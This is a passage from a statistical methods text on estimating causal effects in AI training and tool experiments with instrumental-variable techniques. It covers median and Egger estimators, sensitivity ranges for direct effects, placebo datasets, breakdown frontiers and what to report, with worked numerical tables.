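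One solution is to take the median of the ratios. In large samples, the median is correct if more than half of the instruments are valid, however wrong the others are. *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* proposes a weighted median that gives more weight to more precise ratios, so the valid instruments must have at least half of the total weight.

Egger regression instead allows every instrument to be invalid. *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments* adapted it from a test for bias in collections of medical studies. The analyst plots each instrument's effect on the outcome against its effect on uptake and fits a straight line that doesn't have to pass through zero. The slope estimates the effect of uptake, and the intercept estimates the average direct effect:

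effect on score = intercept + slope × effect on uptake.

Egger regression works even if none of the instruments is valid, as long as their direct effects on the outcome are unrelated to their strength. The median doesn't require that condition, but it does require some of the instruments to be valid.

The next table applies these methods to four invented datasets, which raise the share of models that check their steps by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percentage points. The true effect of checking is 20 points. The pooled estimate is the slope from two-stage least squares with equal-sized groups.

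| Direct effects | Wald ratios | Falsification-adaptive set | Median | Pooled | Egger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 points for the strongest dataset, none for the others | 20, 20, 20, 35 | 20 to 35 | 20 | 32 | 38 |
| +2 points for every dataset | 40, 30, 26.7, 25 | 25 to 40 | 28.3 | 24 | 20 |
| +1 point for every 10 points of uptake | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The median is right only in the first row, where one dataset might have leaked some test questions. The weighted median would be wrong even there, because the strongest dataset would carry about 53% of the weight. Egger regression is right only in the second row and has the largest error of any method in the first. The falsification-adaptive set excludes the true value in the second row, although the datasets clearly disagree. In the third row, every method gives the same wrong answer.

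Each method therefore assumes that the instruments fail in a particular way. Data ablations, which add or remove parts of one training mixture, give several reasons to doubt both assumptions.

A shared pipeline can give most of the datasets the same flaw. If one model wrote all of them, or they all use the answer format that the grader prefers, the median may be unreliable because it requires most of the datasets to be valid. Running ten ablations from that pipeline instead of three would not solve this problem.

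The condition for Egger regression may also fail, because a dataset that is good at teaching models to check their steps is probably also good at teaching mathematics. In genetics, the condition has some general support, since a variant's effects on different traits tend to be uncorrelated. But laboratories choose their datasets to improve related skills. *Interpreting findings from Mendelian randomization using the MR-Egger method* reports simulations in which several variants acted through the same confounder, and the Egger estimate could then be more biased than the standard one. In the training experiments, a general improvement in mathematics would be such a confounder.

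Egger regression also has practical problems. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* describes it as fragile, often low in power and sensitive to influential points. Geneticists may have dozens of variants, but a laboratory with four datasets has only four points on its graph. If the datasets share a control group, chance error in that group shifts all the points together, so the intercept may reflect that error rather than direct effects.

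Bowden (2017), in *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression*, advises against the method when researchers measure uptake and outcome in the same subjects. A laboratory that would otherwise take both from the same models could measure uptake in half of them and scores in the other half. Bowden also found a major flaw in a proposed test of whether direct effects are related to strength, so a laboratory can't rely on that test to confirm that they are unrelated.

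The Egger estimate can even depend on which arm the analyst treats as the baseline. *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization* (Lin, Pan and Pan, 2022) studies this problem for genetic variants, where either form of a gene can serve as the baseline. If the analyst of the datasets in the second row records the weakest one as a removal, with a change in uptake of −10 and a change in score of −4, the estimate rises from 20 to 28.6 even though the data are the same. Analysts usually code every instrument so that it raises uptake.

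A laboratory with only a few datasets should probably show all the ratios and explain which datasets it trusts. The median and Egger estimates are worth adding if there are many datasets from separate sources. If the two estimates agree, that is modest evidence that they are right, because the methods fail in different situations. But they can also fail together, as the third row shows.

### Choosing a range for the direct effect

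A sensitivity analysis is only as good as its range for γ. A researcher who picks the range after seeing the estimate can always find one that preserves the conclusion, so the laboratory should set the range in advance and base it on measurements.

For tools and skills, the best source of a range for γ is an arm in which the agent sees the description but can't use the tool. Suppose 1,000 such runs succeed 52% of the time, compared with 50% for runs with no description. The estimate of γ is 2 points, but its 95% interval is about −2.4 to 6.4, so the effect of use could be anywhere from −0.7 to 14 points even before accounting for sampling error in the effect of assignment. When all three arms belong to one experiment, the laboratory can do better by comparing the full offer directly with the description-only arm, as described earlier. The standard error is then about 3.7 points, no larger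 than that of the original Wald ratio. A range for γ is more useful when the description-only results come from an earlier experiment with a similar agent.

For training data, the laboratory can build a placebo dataset that resembles the real one but leaves out the part meant to change uptake. For example, it could remove the checks from the self-checking proofs and keep the mathematics. The analysis has to allow for the possibility that the placebo still changes uptake slightly. Suppose the full proofs raise scores by 8 points and the share of models that check by 40 percentage points, while the stripped proofs raise scores by 3 points and the share that check by 5 percentage points. Treating all 3 points as the direct effect of the data gives an estimated effect of checking of (8 − 3)/0.40 = 12.5 points. If the two datasets have the same direct effect, the correct calculation is (8 − 3)/(0.40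 − 0.05) = 14.3 points.

Leakage needs to be measured separately. In the arithmetic example, the exercises raised scores by 5 points, of which 2 came from a leak, and half the models acquired the skill. An estimate of the leak's contribution, γ, based on spiking the data might have an error of about 2.5 points, which gives a range for γ of −0.5 to 4.5. The effect of the skill is then between (5 − 4.5)/0.5 = 1 point and (5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 11 points. A cautious laboratory would use a wider range, because 2.5 points is a typical error, not a maximum.

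Direct effects from different sources add up. A new scaffold might have both a helpful description and a larger token budget, and the laboratory then needs a range that covers their combined direct effect. Masten and Poirier recommend plotting a breakdown frontier, which shows every combination of violations that is just large enough to overturn the conclusion. For the tool example, it is the line where the two direct effects add up to 6 points. If the laboratory is confident that the extra budget adds no more than 1 point, the description would have to add at least 5 to overturn the conclusion.

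A laboratory with no measurements can still report the breakdown point and let readers judge. This is better than assuming that γ lies within ±1 point because that range looks small. With 5% uptake, a change of ±1 point in γ changes the estimated effect by ±20 points.

### What to report

Researchers rarely do any of this. Cinelli and Hazlett found a formal sensitivity analysis in only one of 27 *American Economic Review* papers from 2020 that used instruments, and a survey they cite found none in 34 papers from two leading sociology journals. For an AI experiment, the main results fit in a short table, like this one for the tool example.

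| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of assignment | 6 points | 2 to 10 |
| First stage | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| Wald ratio | 10 points | 3 to 17 |
| Effect of use if γ is between 0 and 3 points | 5 to 10 points | −2 to 17 |
| Direct effect that reduces the estimate to zero | 6 points | |
| Direct effect that makes the estimate insignificant | 1.6 points | |

The laboratory should also state how it defined uptake, how many independent units it randomised and where the range for γ came from. It should report every check it planned, including those that passed, and say which violations each check had a realistic chance of detecting. In this example, the instrumental inequalities had no realistic chance of detecting any violation.
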